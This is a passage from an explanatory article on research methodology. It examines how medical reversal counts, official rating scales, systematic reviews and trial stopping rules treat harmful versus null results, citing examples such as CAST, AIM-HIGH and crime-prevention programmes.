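| No significant difference, and no significant harm in the summary | Vitamin A for newborns; antidepressants in Alzheimer's disease; mammograms for women in their forties; chemotherapy through the liver artery; gloves and gowns for all contact in intensive care; hip protectors; nicotine patches in pregnancy; cervical pessaries; spinal steroid injections; off-pump heart bypass (second trial); surgery for a torn knee cartilage | 11 |

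Off-pump bypass, in which surgeons operate on a beating heart, appears twice among the 396 entries. One trial, with 2,203 patients, found 28% more deaths over five years than with the standard operation (interval 3% to 58%). The other, with 4,752 patients, found almost no difference in a combined measure of death, stroke and other serious events. Each entry is a trial, so the same practice can count as both a harm and a null result.

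The weight-loss trial is the clearest case of a sign reversal relative to what was intended, since its designers called the group with the device the "enhanced" group. All the participants were on a programme of dieting, exercise and counselling. Researchers gave 237 of them a wearable activity tracker and an accompanying website, and asked the other 233 to record their own progress on a website. After two years, the people with the device had lost 3.5 kg on average and the others 5.9 kg. The difference was 2.4 kg, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.7, so the trial establishes a harm that matters for anyone whose threshold for a meaningful difference is below 1 kg.

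The trials of the four practices in the top row compared each one with an alternative, so none of them shows that a practice was worse than doing nothing. Both groups in the device trial lost weight, and the comparison group used a self-monitoring website, so the trial shows that the device was worse than the website but not whether it was worse than no tracking. The eye implants did worse than drugs that act on the whole body, off-pump surgery did worse than on-pump surgery, and the machines did worse than paramedics pressing by hand. About 6% of the patients treated with the machine survived to leave hospital, against 10% of those treated by hand, but a cardiac arrest patient would still be much better off with the machine than with no compressions.

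In one small trial, patients with insomnia who had cognitive behavioural therapy slept better than those who took zopiclone, while zopiclone was no different from a placebo on most measures. A reviewer could therefore describe the drug as inferior or as having no effect, depending on which comparison they reported.

The second row covers evidence that using a practice is more harmful than omitting it. In the stroke trial, the control patients went without compression stockings. Blood clots occurred in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, but 64 patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 16 of those without. In the heart failure trial, 21.9% of patients with a catheter had adverse events, compared with 11.5% of those whose doctors relied on examination alone, and the catheter made no difference to how long patients stayed alive and out of hospital. The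 main outcome was a null result in both trials, but the practice probably did net harm, because patients had more complications and no measurable benefit.

Of the 11 trials in the last row, six had estimates that leaned towards benefit and three towards harm, while the summaries of the other two don't make the direction clear. The mammography trial randomised about 161,000 women and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer in the group invited for yearly screening, with an interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. In the vitamin A trial, which included about 23,000 newborns in Ghana, 12% more babies died in the group that received the supplement, with an interval from 5% fewer to 33% more. Neither result was significant, so both practices were counted as reversals for failing to reduce deaths, even though the results are compatible with a large benefit from screening and a large harm from vitamin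 A.

There may still be good reasons to be wary of mammograms at that age. The Cochrane review cited alongside the trial warns that screening can do serious harm by finding cancers that would never have caused trouble. But this argument is about net harm and needs evidence about overdiagnosis, which a null result on deaths does not provide.

### How official ratings treat harm

Many decision-makers see only a grade on an official scale, not the reversal counts or the trials. These scales differ in which kinds of results they combine into a single grade.

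The US Preventive Services Task Force grades screening tests and other preventive care. It gives a D to services it recommends against because it is at least moderately certain that they have no net benefit or do more harm than good, so a useless test and a dangerous one get the same grade. When the Task Force cannot judge the balance of benefits and harms, it instead issues a statement that the evidence is insufficient. Because it weighs benefits against harms rather than asking only whether one outcome was significant, a service that saves some lives can still get a D if it does more harm in other ways.

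CrimeSolutions, a website on which the US National Institute of Justice rates crime prevention programmes, used to combine harmful and null results in one rating. Under the old method, reviewers put a rigorous study in Class 3 if it found significant harm and in Class 4 if it found no significant effect, but a programme with a single study of either class was rated "Ineffective" overall. CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025* reports that 27% of rated programmes were in that category, but does not say how many were harmful and how many had no effect.

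One study that found harm could also outweigh several that found benefit. A programme with two rigorous studies showing benefit and one showing harm was rated "Ineffective". The rule is cautious and perhaps sensible, but "Ineffective" is a strange label for a programme that apparently helped people in two studies and harmed them in a third.

CrimeSolutions once called this category "No Effects" and warned that a programme in it was unlikely to achieve its aim and "may result in a negative outcome(s)". The warning applied to every programme in the category, whatever its studies had found. NCJA's *NIJ Finds No Effects in Study of Evidence on Ceasefire Detroit* reports that Detroit's Ceasefire programme against gun violence received this warning after an evaluation found no statistically significant differences in weapons arrests or shootings. Those results did not establish that Ceasefire did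 nothing or that it was dangerous, though residents could have read the label either way.

In 2025 CrimeSolutions began to rate each outcome separately and gave harm its own category. Under its *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings*, an outcome is rated "Negative Effect" if the average effect across good studies is negative and significant, and "Ineffective" if it is not significant. For example, CrimeSolutions' *Rated Programs* lists police body cameras in Australia as Effective for increasing the number of field interviews, Ineffective for increasing convictions and for reducing assaults on officers, and having Negative Effects on police use of force and citizens' complaints. A single overall rating would have omitted most of this detail. Programmes not reviewed since the change keep their old single rating, so "Ineffective" on the site can still mean either no significant effect or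 harm.

The new scale separates harm from null results, but it does not separate a negligible effect from an imprecise estimate. "Inconclusive Evidence" mostly reflects the quality of the studies, and a small, well-run trial with a wide interval counts as "Ineffective". CrimeSolutions' own worked example pools two studies of arrests and, because of a discrepancy in the inputs, gives two versions of the result. The effect size is 0.284 (interval 0.002 to 0.566) in the first and 0.296 (interval −0.009 to 0.601) in the second. If the studies were of high quality, the programme would be rated "Effective" in the first version and "Ineffective" in the second, even though its estimated effect is slightly larger in the second.

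| Scale | Shown harmful | Shown negligible | Too imprecise to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reversal counts | Reversal | Reversal | Reversal |
| Preventive Services Task Force | Grade D | Grade D | Insufficient evidence |
| CrimeSolutions before 2025 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Ineffective |
| CrimeSolutions since 2025 | Negative Effect | Ineffective | Ineffective |

In education ratings, harm works mainly as a veto. The What Works Clearinghouse, through which the US Department of Education reviews research on teaching, reserves its top rating for programmes with positive effects and "no overriding negative effects", as Pollard (2022), an official at the department's research institute, puts it. A harmful finding can therefore disqualify a programme from that rating in a way that a null finding does not. Under Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures Update* (2026), which covers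 another set of ratings for school programmes, significant negative effects can override positive ones across outcomes, year groups, sites and studies, but non-significant results do not count as negative. These scales separate harm from no effect, but a large harm in a small study will usually not reach significance, and then it doesn't count against the programme.

Some scales also require more evidence of harm than of benefit, although a cautious school or police force would, if anything, want the reverse. The current CrimeSolutions scale rates a significant benefit from weaker studies as "Promising", as long as no individual study found a negative effect, but it rates an equally significant harm from equally weak studies as "Inconclusive Evidence". An early rating scheme from the What Works Clearinghouse had a similar imbalance. It classed positive effects that were large but not significant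 as "substantively important", but left the equivalent negative effects among the "indeterminate" findings.

### When one category is enough

Combining harm with failure is reasonable when both lead to the same decision, as they usually do when the question is what to pay for. Under US law, private insurers must cover services with an A or B grade from the Task Force without charging patients a share of the cost, as the Association of Health Care Journalists explains. A service with a D falls outside this requirement whatever the reason for its grade. Herrera-Perez and colleagues compiled their list mainly to help doctors abandon practices, and *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) likewise offers a framework for deciding what to give up. The cancer drug bevacizumab cost $88,000 per patient per year, and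 later evidence showed that it did not help women with metastatic breast cancer live longer. US regulators withdrew their approval for that use in 2011 without needing to show that the drug shortened anyone's life.

Adding imprecise results to the category is harder to defend, even for decisions about funding. A service that stops paying for everything without a significant benefit will sometimes abandon a practice that works. In a trial of 1,050 pregnant smokers, 9.4% quit with nicotine patches and 7.6% with a placebo. Patches are on the reversal list because that difference could have been due to chance. The confidence interval for the odds of quitting with patches ran from 18% lower to 96% higher than with a placebo. A funder might reasonably decline to pay for patches on that evidence, or pay for a larger trial, but should not conclude that patches don't work. The Task Force's grade D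 is better on this point because it combines only the two findings that justify the same advice.

Other decisions do depend on whether a treatment did nothing or did harm. Doctors who learn that a past treatment was harmful may need to find and examine the patients who received it, whereas if it was only useless, they owe those patients little more than an apology. Harm also calls for faster action. A care home that reads the hip protector trial can stop ordering the protectors and let residents who like theirs keep them, but an ambulance service that believes the chest-compression trial should take the machines off its vehicles before the next shift.

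## How often harm appears when results are sorted by direction

Reviewers who counted medical reversals coded harmful and null results the same way, so their counts can't show how often a disappointing treatment does harm. Other reviewers separated the two by taking every trial an organisation had funded, or every study in a set of systematic reviews, and recording which side each result favoured. Across seven such collections from medicine and crime prevention, between 2% and 10% of results showed significant harm. For two of the collections, reviewers also recorded how precise the results were, and in both, most of the unsuccessful results were inconclusive.

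### Six categories instead of two

Dent and Raftery (2011), in *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, sorted the results of trials funded by the Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for trials that matter to Britain's National Health Service. They used six categories that the cancer researcher Benjamin Djulbegovic and colleagues had devised for trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute. A result's category depends on where the 95% confidence interval for the main outcome lies relative to zero and to an important difference in either direction. Dent and Raftery usually took the important difference from the trial's sample size calculation, which is based on the size of effect the researchers wanted to be able to detect.

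| Category | What the 95% interval includes | US cancer comparisons | UK comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly favours the new treatment | Only benefit | 176 (27%) | 16 (19%) |
| Significantly favours the control | Only harm | 45 (7%) | 4 (5%) |
| True negative | Zero, but no important difference either way | 12 (2%) | 19 (22%) |
| Inconclusive, favouring the new treatment | Zero and an important benefit, but no important harm | 84 (13%) | 15 (18%) |
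| Inconclusive, favouring the control | Zero and an important harm, but no important benefit | 119 (18%) | 11 (13%) |
| Truly inconclusive | Both an important benefit and an important harm | 218 (33%) | 20 (24%) |
| Total | | 654 | 85 |

The table counts comparisons because a trial with three groups or several main outcomes can supply more than one.

One of the UK trials compared short-term counselling with care from a GP alone for patients with chronic depression. The researchers measured depression with a questionnaire on which higher scores are worse, and treated 3.5 points as the smallest important difference. After a year, the counselled patients scored 1.18 points higher, with an interval from 1.56 points lower to 3.92 points higher. The interval rules out an important benefit but not an important harm, so Dent and Raftery classed the result as inconclusive in favour of the control.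 The rule for reversal counts would have classed it as negative.

The education authority's four imaginary trials show how this scheme differs from three-sided testing. If the important difference is 0.10 standard deviations, the chess club would be a true negative and the summer school truly inconclusive. The maths app and the homework club would both significantly favour the control, although only the app's trial established a harm large enough to matter. The 45 US and four UK comparisons that significantly favoured the control therefore establish the direction of an effect, but not necessarily its importance.

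### What the unsuccessful comparisons had in common

In both collections, the new treatment did better in about four out of five significant results. To see how often a treatment that fails to beat its comparator is worse, we can exclude these successes, which leaves 478 comparisons in the US collection and 69 in the UK one.

| Result among the non-successes | US cancer | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly worse than the control | 45 (9%) | 4 (6%) |
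| Inconclusive, with an important harm still possible | 337 (71%) | 31 (45%) |
| Inconclusive, with an important harm ruled out | 84 (18%) | 15 (22%) |
| True negative | 12 (3%) | 19 (28%) |

In total, 88% of the US non-successes and 67% of the UK ones were unresolved. The researchers had ruled out an important harm in only 20% of the US non-successes, compared with 49% of the UK ones. In the other 80% of US non-successes, patients might have been appreciably better off without the change in treatment.

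The UK figure of 6% comes from four of 69 comparisons. If all 69 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 14%. The real uncertainty is greater because some comparisons came from the same trial. The full set of 85 came from 51 trials, one of which supplied 12.

The truly inconclusive comparisons were very imprecise. An interval that includes both an important benefit and an important harm must be at least twice as wide as the important difference. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error must be more than half the important difference, and a trial with a standard error that large has at best about a 50% chance of detecting that difference. A trial that really had 80% power would produce an interval only 1.4 times as wide as the important difference, which is too narrow to include both an important benefit and an important harm, whatever the result.

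Recruitment problems explain only some of this imprecision. Of the 20 truly inconclusive UK comparisons, 12 came from trials that missed their recruitment targets, but Dent and Raftery found shortfalls about as often in the other categories. If a trial was planned with 80% power, a shortfall alone could widen the interval enough to make the result truly inconclusive only if the trial recruited less than half its target. Outcomes probably varied more than the researchers had assumed when planning the trials.

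Dent and Raftery suggest three reasons why true negatives were so much more common in the UK collection. The UK trials had nearly twice as many participants on average (670 against 347). They also tested treatments under everyday conditions, which tend to weaken effects and keep estimates close to zero. Finally, Djulbegovic's team used the same important difference for every cancer trial, a relative risk (or similar ratio) below 0.8 or above 1.2, whereas the UK thresholds varied from trial to trial.

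The share of non-significant results counted as true negatives can depend heavily on how the term is defined. Kumar, Soares and Djulbegovic, in *High proportion of high quality randomized clinical trials conducted by the NCI*, sorted 261 results from three of the US institute's research groups. They had data for 148 non-significant results and classed 98 of them (66%) as true negatives. In the collection of 654, only 12 of the 433 non-significant comparisons (3%) were true negatives. Kumar and colleagues describe a true negative in their diagram as a result that excludes benefit from the experimental treatment, so a result could apparently qualify even if it left a large harm possible. That rule is sensible for a doctor deciding whether to adopt a new treatment, but it puts some possible harms under a label that sounds like proof of no effect.

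Kumar and colleagues also found proportionally more harm. Of their 261 results, 65 significantly favoured the new treatment and 28 the standard one, so the new treatment was significantly worse in 14% of the non-successes, compared with 9% in the larger collection. This share depends on which research groups reviewers include, even among cancer trials funded by a single institute.

### Worse than another treatment

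Most of these results do not show whether a treatment was worse than nothing. In the UK collection, 72 of the 85 comparisons were between two active treatments, and only 13 were against a placebo or no treatment.

Trial reports often don't make clear what the control group received. *Clinical trial metadata* (Raftery, Young and Stanton, 2015) examined 123 trials from the same UK programme. The control group received standard care in 65 of them, a placebo in ten, the next best service in three and no treatment in two. The reports of the other 43 gave too little detail to classify the control. Even "standard care" can mean anything from an effective drug to an occasional appointment.

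How surprising it is for a new treatment to do worse also depends on what it is compared with. Cochrane's *New treatments versus established treatments in randomized trials* pools four collections of publicly funded trials, with 743 trials and nearly 300,000 patients in total. On average, new treatments did only slightly better than established ones. Slightly more than half of new treatments can be expected to do better and slightly less than half worse, though few will be substantially better. It is therefore common for a new treatment to do worse than an established one, but this does not mean that nearly half of new treatments injure people.

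Research ethics partly explains this near balance. Doctors should randomise patients only when they are uncertain which treatment is better, so a treatment that everybody expects to be harmful should never reach a trial, and one with an obvious, dramatic benefit may not need one. The share of harmful results among trials therefore can't be applied to unscreened ideas. Cochrane also cautions that its four collections contain less than 1% of all randomised trials and no commercially sponsored ones.

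Results were more favorable in a commercial collection of trials. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to publish the results of all its trials when it settled a lawsuit in 2004, so Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Treatment Success in Cancer*, could compare its cancer trials with those of a publicly funded Canadian group without worrying that either had hidden its failures. The company's new treatments were significantly better in 21 of 50 comparisons and significantly worse in one. The Canadian group's were significantly better in 21 of 84 and significantly worse in five. When the successes are left out, new treatments were significantly worse in 3% of the company's comparisons and 8% of the Canadian group's.

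The company's drugs were not necessarily safer. Anti-sickness drugs made up 74% of its comparisons, and survival was the main outcome in only 6%, compared with 48% of the Canadian comparisons. A trial testing whether an anti-sickness drug reduces vomiting is unlikely to find an increase, and its result is little evidence about other harms. The company and the Canadian group used placebos or untreated controls about equally often, in roughly a fifth of comparisons, but apparently in different circumstances. All 11 of the company's trials with such controls gave significant results, compared with three of ten Canadian trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues question whether the company was uncertain about the outcome when it chose a placebo.

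Results can look much less favourable in trials that measure survival in a disease with few good treatments. *Twenty-Seven Years of Phase III Trials* covers 52 trials in patients with advanced small-cell lung cancer. Survival differed significantly in 13 of them, and in five of those the control group lived longer. Those five are 10% of all the trials and 11% of the trials that found no significant survival benefit. Five trials are too few for a reliable rate, but the harm was to survival, the outcome patients probably cared about most.

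### Twenty-two harmful effects in crime prevention

McCord showed that well-run crime prevention programmes can increase offending, but chose the examples because they did harm. To find out how common such results were, Welsh and Rocque (2014), in *When crime prevention harms*, used 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social policy. The reviews covered 574 studies of programmes aimed at individuals, with 645 estimates of the effect on offending. Of these, 232 (36%) were desirable, 391 (61%) were null and 22 (3%) were harmful. Among the 413 estimates that did not show a benefit, 5% showed harm.

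Welsh and Rocque counted an effect as harmful if offending was significantly worse in the treatment group than in the control group. They used a summary measure of offending where there was one, and the latest follow-up where there were several. Using the latest follow-up excludes harms that fade. Three years after a programme for disruptive boys in Montréal ended, mothers of boys in the treatment group reported more delinquency than mothers of boys in the control group. Teachers and the boys did not, and much longer follow-ups found no harm, so the early result did not count.

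Welsh and Rocque stress that a harmful effect in one study does not make a programme harmful overall. Ten of the 22 studies also reported null or positive effects on other outcomes. Even if all 645 estimates came from programmes that made no difference, about 16 would show significant harm by chance, because a two-sided test at the 5% level falsely indicates harm 2.5% of the time. Many of the programmes probably did reduce crime, so the expected number of false results is lower than 16, but they could still account for a good part of the 22.

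The harmful results were not spread evenly, though, and chance is a poor explanation for some of the clusters.

| Type of programme | Estimates | Desirable | Null | Harmful | False alarms expected if no programme had any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight (prison visits meant to frighten young people) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Boot camps | 43 | 4 | 34 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 1.4 |
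| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 | 3.9 |
| Mentoring | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.5 |

Drug courts, which supervise offenders through treatment, had as many harmful results as boot camps but also had 71 desirable ones. Scared Straight had no desirable results. Someone who knew only that 3% of crime prevention results were harmful would greatly underestimate the risk of Scared Straight and perhaps overestimate the risk of drug courts.

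Study quality is another reason for caution. Welsh and Rocque coded only three of the 22 harmful results as coming from experiments, including both Scared Straight results. The other 19, including all five for boot camps, came from studies that compared groups formed in some other way, so the people who entered the programme may already have been more likely to reoffend.

The count may also miss a good deal of harm. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which McCord had followed up, is the best-known example of a harmful programme, but it is not among the 22 because none of the 15 reviews covered it. The count also does not separate precise null results from imprecise ones, so some of the 391 null results could come from harmful programmes.

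### Side effects in Cochrane reviews

The reviews of cancer, UK and crime prevention studies looked for harm in the outcome that an intervention was meant to improve. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues looked instead at outcomes that Cochrane reviews had listed as harms. They took a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and early 2021 and found 1,567 interventions that met their criteria. The reviews had compared each intervention with a placebo, no treatment or usual care, so the results come closer to showing whether it was worse than nothing, though Howick and colleagues note that usual care sometimes included a competing treatment.

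The reviews reported some measure of harm for 577 of the 1,567 interventions, and 127 of these had a statistically significant harmful effect. That is 22% of the interventions whose harms were measured and 8.1% of all interventions, but the 8.1% counts every unmeasured intervention as harmless. The 22% may not apply to the other 990 interventions, because researchers are probably more likely to measure harms where they expect to find them. The reviews quantified harms for 53% of drugs but only 11% of behavioural and psychological treatments. The data alone show only that the true share is between 8%, if none of the unmeasured interventions had a harmful effect, and 71%, if all of them did.

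Most of the evidence concerns drugs, which account for 107 of the 127 harmful effects. Among interventions whose harms were measured, 25% of drugs and 14% of other interventions had a significant effect. By the reviews' own ratings, the quality of the evidence was high for 18 of the 127 harmful effects, moderate for 58, and low or very low for 51.

None of these figures measures how often an intervention does more harm than good. A drug that prolongs the lives of cancer patients and also makes them vomit has a significant harmful effect, yet most patients would want to take it. Howick and colleagues did not weigh each intervention's benefits against its harms. They found 87 interventions with high-quality evidence of benefit, and their method allowed the same intervention to appear among both the 87 and the 127. Only two of the 127 harmful effects concerned deaths, and the others could range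 from a dry mouth to organ damage.

The count can also understate harm. Howick and colleagues recorded only the first harm that a review listed, so they would not count an intervention if the first entry was harmless and the second dangerous. An intervention can also do net harm through several side effects that are each too rare to reach statistical significance.

The cancer, UK and crime prevention figures cover the intended outcome and leave out most side effects, so they are not rates of net harm either.

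### Why the shares cannot be averaged

The main figures in this table are shares of all the results in a collection. The figures in parentheses are shares calculated without the successes. In the last row, they instead exclude interventions whose harms the reviews had not measured.

| Field | Comparator | What counted as harm | Denominator | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, US public trials | Standard treatment | Significantly worse main outcome | 654 comparisons (478) | 7% (9%) |
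| Mixed medicine, UK public trials | Another active treatment in 85% | Significantly worse main outcome | 85 comparisons (69) | 5% (6%) |
| Cancer, Canadian public trials | Another active treatment in 79% | Significantly worse main outcome | 84 comparisons (63) | 6% (8%) |
| Cancer, GlaxoSmithKline trials | Another active treatment in 78% | Significantly worse main outcome | 50 comparisons (29) | 2% (3%) |
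| Small-cell lung cancer | Control treatment | Significantly shorter survival | 52 trials (44) | 10% (11%) |
| Crime prevention | Usual services, another sanction or no programme | Significantly worse offending at the latest follow-up | 645 estimates (413) | 3% (5%) |
| Mixed medicine, Cochrane reviews | Placebo, no treatment or usual care | Significant effect on the first-listed harm | 1,567 interventions (577) | 8% (22%) |

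The simple average of the seven main shares is about 6%, but it is not meaningful because it combines different kinds of results. Some treatments did worse than a good alternative, while some programmes did worse than no programme, and the harms range from nausea to extra deaths. Weighting the collections by size would not help, because the Cochrane interventions would then make up half of the total and the average would mostly measure drug side effects.

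The shares also depend on how large the trials were. Suppose a quarter of all probation programmes raise reoffending from 40% to 45%, and researchers test every programme in a trial with 500 people in each group. Such a trial would detect that rise 36% of the time, so about 9% of all the trials would correctly report significant harm. With 1,530 people in each group, the figure would be 20%, although the programmes would be no more harmful. A field can therefore have a low share of harmful results because its interventions are safe or because its studies are small.

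A more informative approach is to estimate how the true effects of similar interventions vary, and then what share would be large enough to matter. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* describes a way to do this, using the example of maternity care in which women see the same midwives throughout. It counts a cut of at least 20% in the risk of a caesarean as an important benefit and a rise of at least 25% as an important harm. In settings like those already studied, an estimated 9.4% of true effects would be important benefits, 0.2% would be important harms and 90.4% would fall in between. Unlike a count of significant results, these estimates allow for the imprecision of individual studies. But they are meaningful only because the studies tested similar care, measured the same outcome and used the same thresholds, and the seven collections do not share an intervention type, an outcome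 or a set of thresholds.

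## Why trials often end before harm is established

Small samples are one reason counts of significant results can understate harm. Another is that researchers usually run a trial to find out whether a treatment works, and they can often answer that before they know whether it does harm. If they stop then, they spare participants further risk but may publish a null result that is compatible with serious harm. Other harms never enter the counts because nobody measured them or nobody published the measurements.

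### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were about four times as likely to die as those without. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, and many doctors concluded that the drugs would also save lives. Regulators had approved encainide and flecainide for serious rhythm disorders, but doctors also prescribed them for mild ones. DeMets and Friedman note in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that earlier trials had not shown that these drugs prevented deaths.

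The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored CAST to settle the matter. Prasad and Cifu recount that recruitment was slow because many cardiologists thought it unethical to risk a patient getting the placebo. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 heart attack survivors who had extra beats but few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and the investigators randomised only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. Half of these patients stayed on the drug that had reduced their extra beats, and the other half switched to a placebo.

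In April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Over an average of ten months, they caused about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The final count of deaths and cardiac arrests, including eight patients who were resuscitated, was 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

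Prasad and Cifu cite an estimate that the practice killed 50,000 Americans. CAST alone can't confirm that figure, which depends on how many people took the drugs, how long they took them, and whether their risk was similar to that of the trial's patients. But the trial does establish that the drugs worsened the outcome they were supposed to improve.

### Testing only for benefit

The investigators originally planned CAST as a one-sided test of benefit, which can show only whether patients on the treatment did better than the others. At the 5% level, such a test finds a benefit if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors from zero in the direction of benefit. A two-sided test at the same level can detect either benefit or harm, but the estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Under the original plan, the final analysis would have given the same result, "benefit not shown",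 for a drug that did nothing and for one that more than doubled the death rate.

According to DeMets and Friedman, the investigators reasoned that demonstrating harm was not the trial's main purpose and that a monitoring board was unlikely to let the trial run long enough to demonstrate it. A monitoring board is an independent committee that reviews the results as they accumulate, while the investigators remain unaware of them.

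CAST's investigators planned a one-sided trial, but its board changed the plan in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled. The board tightened the test of benefit from 5% to 2.5%, so that showing benefit would require 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary two-sided test. This reduced the trial's power from 90% to about 85%. The board also added a boundary for harm that was as strict as the one for benefit, but called it advisory so that it could still use its judgement. It therefore monitored the trial for harm from the start, and the results had crossed the harm boundary when it stopped the two drugs.

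A board would probably have noticed 56 deaths against 22 under any design. A one-sided plan is more dangerous when the harm is smaller, because nobody has decided in advance how much evidence of harm would be enough to stop the trial.

*The Alternative Hypothesis* (1989) concludes that trials meant to confirm a drug's efficacy should always use one-sided tests. This makes sense for a new drug, which a regulator would refuse whether it was useless or harmful, but less sense for drugs that doctors already prescribe. Moyé (2006), in *One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Testing*, objects that testing only for benefit reflects researchers' belief that their treatment cannot do harm, and that this belief has repeatedly proved wrong.

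*Confidence intervals with control of the sign error in low power settings* (Owen, 2016) examines the argument that a one-sided test is justified when researchers already know the direction of the effect. This justification requires their doubt about the direction to be small compared with the significance level. For a test at the 5% level, they must be much more than 95% sure that the treatment does no harm. Many cardiologists seem to have been that sure about encainide and flecainide.

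### Boundaries for benefit, harm and futility

Boards examine the results several times during a trial. One extra look halfway through raises the false positive rate from 5% to 8.3%, according to course notes from the University of Washington. With five equally spaced looks, the rate is about 14%. Boards therefore require stronger evidence to stop a trial early.

A trial can require weaker evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit (DeMets, Pocock and Julian, 1999). In MERIT-HF, a trial of metoprolol for heart failure, the monitoring board required a benefit of 3.5 standard errors to stop early. For harm, it required only 2.6 standard errors at first and 2.3 by the end, partly because doctors had worried that drugs of this type might be dangerous for these patients.

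A futility boundary is instead based on whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of showing a benefit. The board calculates conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant benefit given the results so far. It often assumes that for the rest of the trial the treatment will work as well as the investigators had hoped. If the probability is very low even under this assumption, the board may recommend stopping.

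Suppose the probation service plans a mentoring trial with 1,500 people in each group, which gives it about an 80% chance of detecting a cut in reoffending from 40% to 35%. Halfway through, 315 of 750 mentored people have reoffended (42%), compared with 300 of 750 others (40%). For the trial to end with a significant benefit, the second half would have to show a cut of about 9 points. Even if mentoring really cuts reoffending by 5 points, the chance of that is only about 6%. This chance is called conditional power, and a board that stops trials whenever it is below 10% would stop this one.

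The estimate at that point is +2 points, with an interval from −3 to +7. The service knows that mentoring is very unlikely to achieve the planned cut, but not whether it makes people more likely to reoffend. If the true effect were a rise of 5 points, the completed trial would have had about an even chance of a significant result showing harm.

This usually happens under these rules when a programme does moderate harm. Suppose mentoring truly raises reoffending by 5 points, and the board uses the 10% futility rule and a harm boundary of 2.6 standard errors.

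| Result of the halfway look | Probability |
|---|---|
| Crosses the harm boundary | 26% |
| Meets the futility rule but not the harm boundary | 67% |
| Meets neither, so the trial continues | 7% |

In about two-thirds of such trials, the board would stop for futility before the evidence met its standard for harm. In 43% of them, the result would not even be significant by an ordinary test, so it would enter the literature as a null result. The harm boundary is working as intended in these trials, but it takes more data to cross than the futility boundary.

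### Niacin and the AIM-HIGH trial

Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL cholesterol, and people with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks. Extended-release niacin was an $800 million-a-year industry by 2011, according to Prasad and Cifu. In the AIM-HIGH trial, 3,414 patients with cardiovascular disease, almost all of whom were already taking statins, received either high doses of extended-release niacin or a placebo.

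*Niacin in Patients with Low HDL Cholesterol Levels Receiving Intensive Statin Therapy* (Boden, Probstfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a one-sided design with 85% power to detect a 25% cut in a combined measure of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. The plan had stopping boundaries for efficacy and lack of efficacy, but the paper mentions none for harm. In April 2011, the board recommended stopping because the results had crossed the boundary for lack of efficacy and because there were more strokes than expected in the niacin group. In *Teleconference Remarks* (2011), Probstfield put the chance of showing the planned benefit at less than 1 in 10,000.

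Niacin raised HDL cholesterol as expected. In the hazard ratios below, a value above 1 means that events were more frequent with niacin than in the other group.

| Outcome | Niacin (1,718 patients) | Placebo (1,696 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cardiovascular events | 282 | 274 | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 96 | 82 | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.56) |
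| Ischaemic stroke | 29 | 18 | 1.61 (0.89 to 2.90) |

The first row rules out the 25% cut that the investigators had hoped for. The other two are consistent with anything from a modest benefit to 56% more deaths and nearly three times as many strokes. "Niacin didn't work" is a fair summary of the first row, but it doesn't cover the possible harms in the other two.

Finishing AIM-HIGH would probably not have settled whether niacin raised mortality. A trial needs about 1,400 deaths for an 80% chance of detecting a 16% rise in mortality, and AIM-HIGH had 178. Only a much larger trial could resolve the question, and one was already under way.

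That trial, HPS2-THRIVE, tested niacin combined with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the flushing niacin causes. It found no significant reduction in major cardiovascular events. The American College of Cardiology's *HPS2-THRIVE* (2014) reports that more patients on the combination developed diabetes (5.7% against 4.3%) and more had trouble controlling their diabetes (11.1% against 7.5%). The NHS's *Effects of Extended Release Niacin with Laropiprant in High Risk Patients* reports a not quite statistically significant 9% rise in deaths (P = 0.08), or one extra death per 200 patients.

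The evidence that niacin increases deaths remains suggestive. Combining the two trials, weighted by precision, gives about 10% more deaths with niacin, with an interval from roughly zero to 20%. The input figures are rounded, so it is unclear whether that result is statistically significant. The HPS2-THRIVE investigators expected their findings to apply to all high-dose niacin, but *Niacin and Stroke*, a later review, cautions that laropiprant may have caused some of the side effects.

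Niacin's lack of benefit is better established than any increase in deaths. *Beyond LDL-C*, a review of treatments for blood fats, cites a meta-analysis of 17 niacin trials that found no reduction in cardiovascular disease. Niacin has since left the European market. For patients already taking statins, it had no detectable benefit and several serious side effects, so it probably did net harm, whether or not it also increased deaths.

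### Whether to stop or find out

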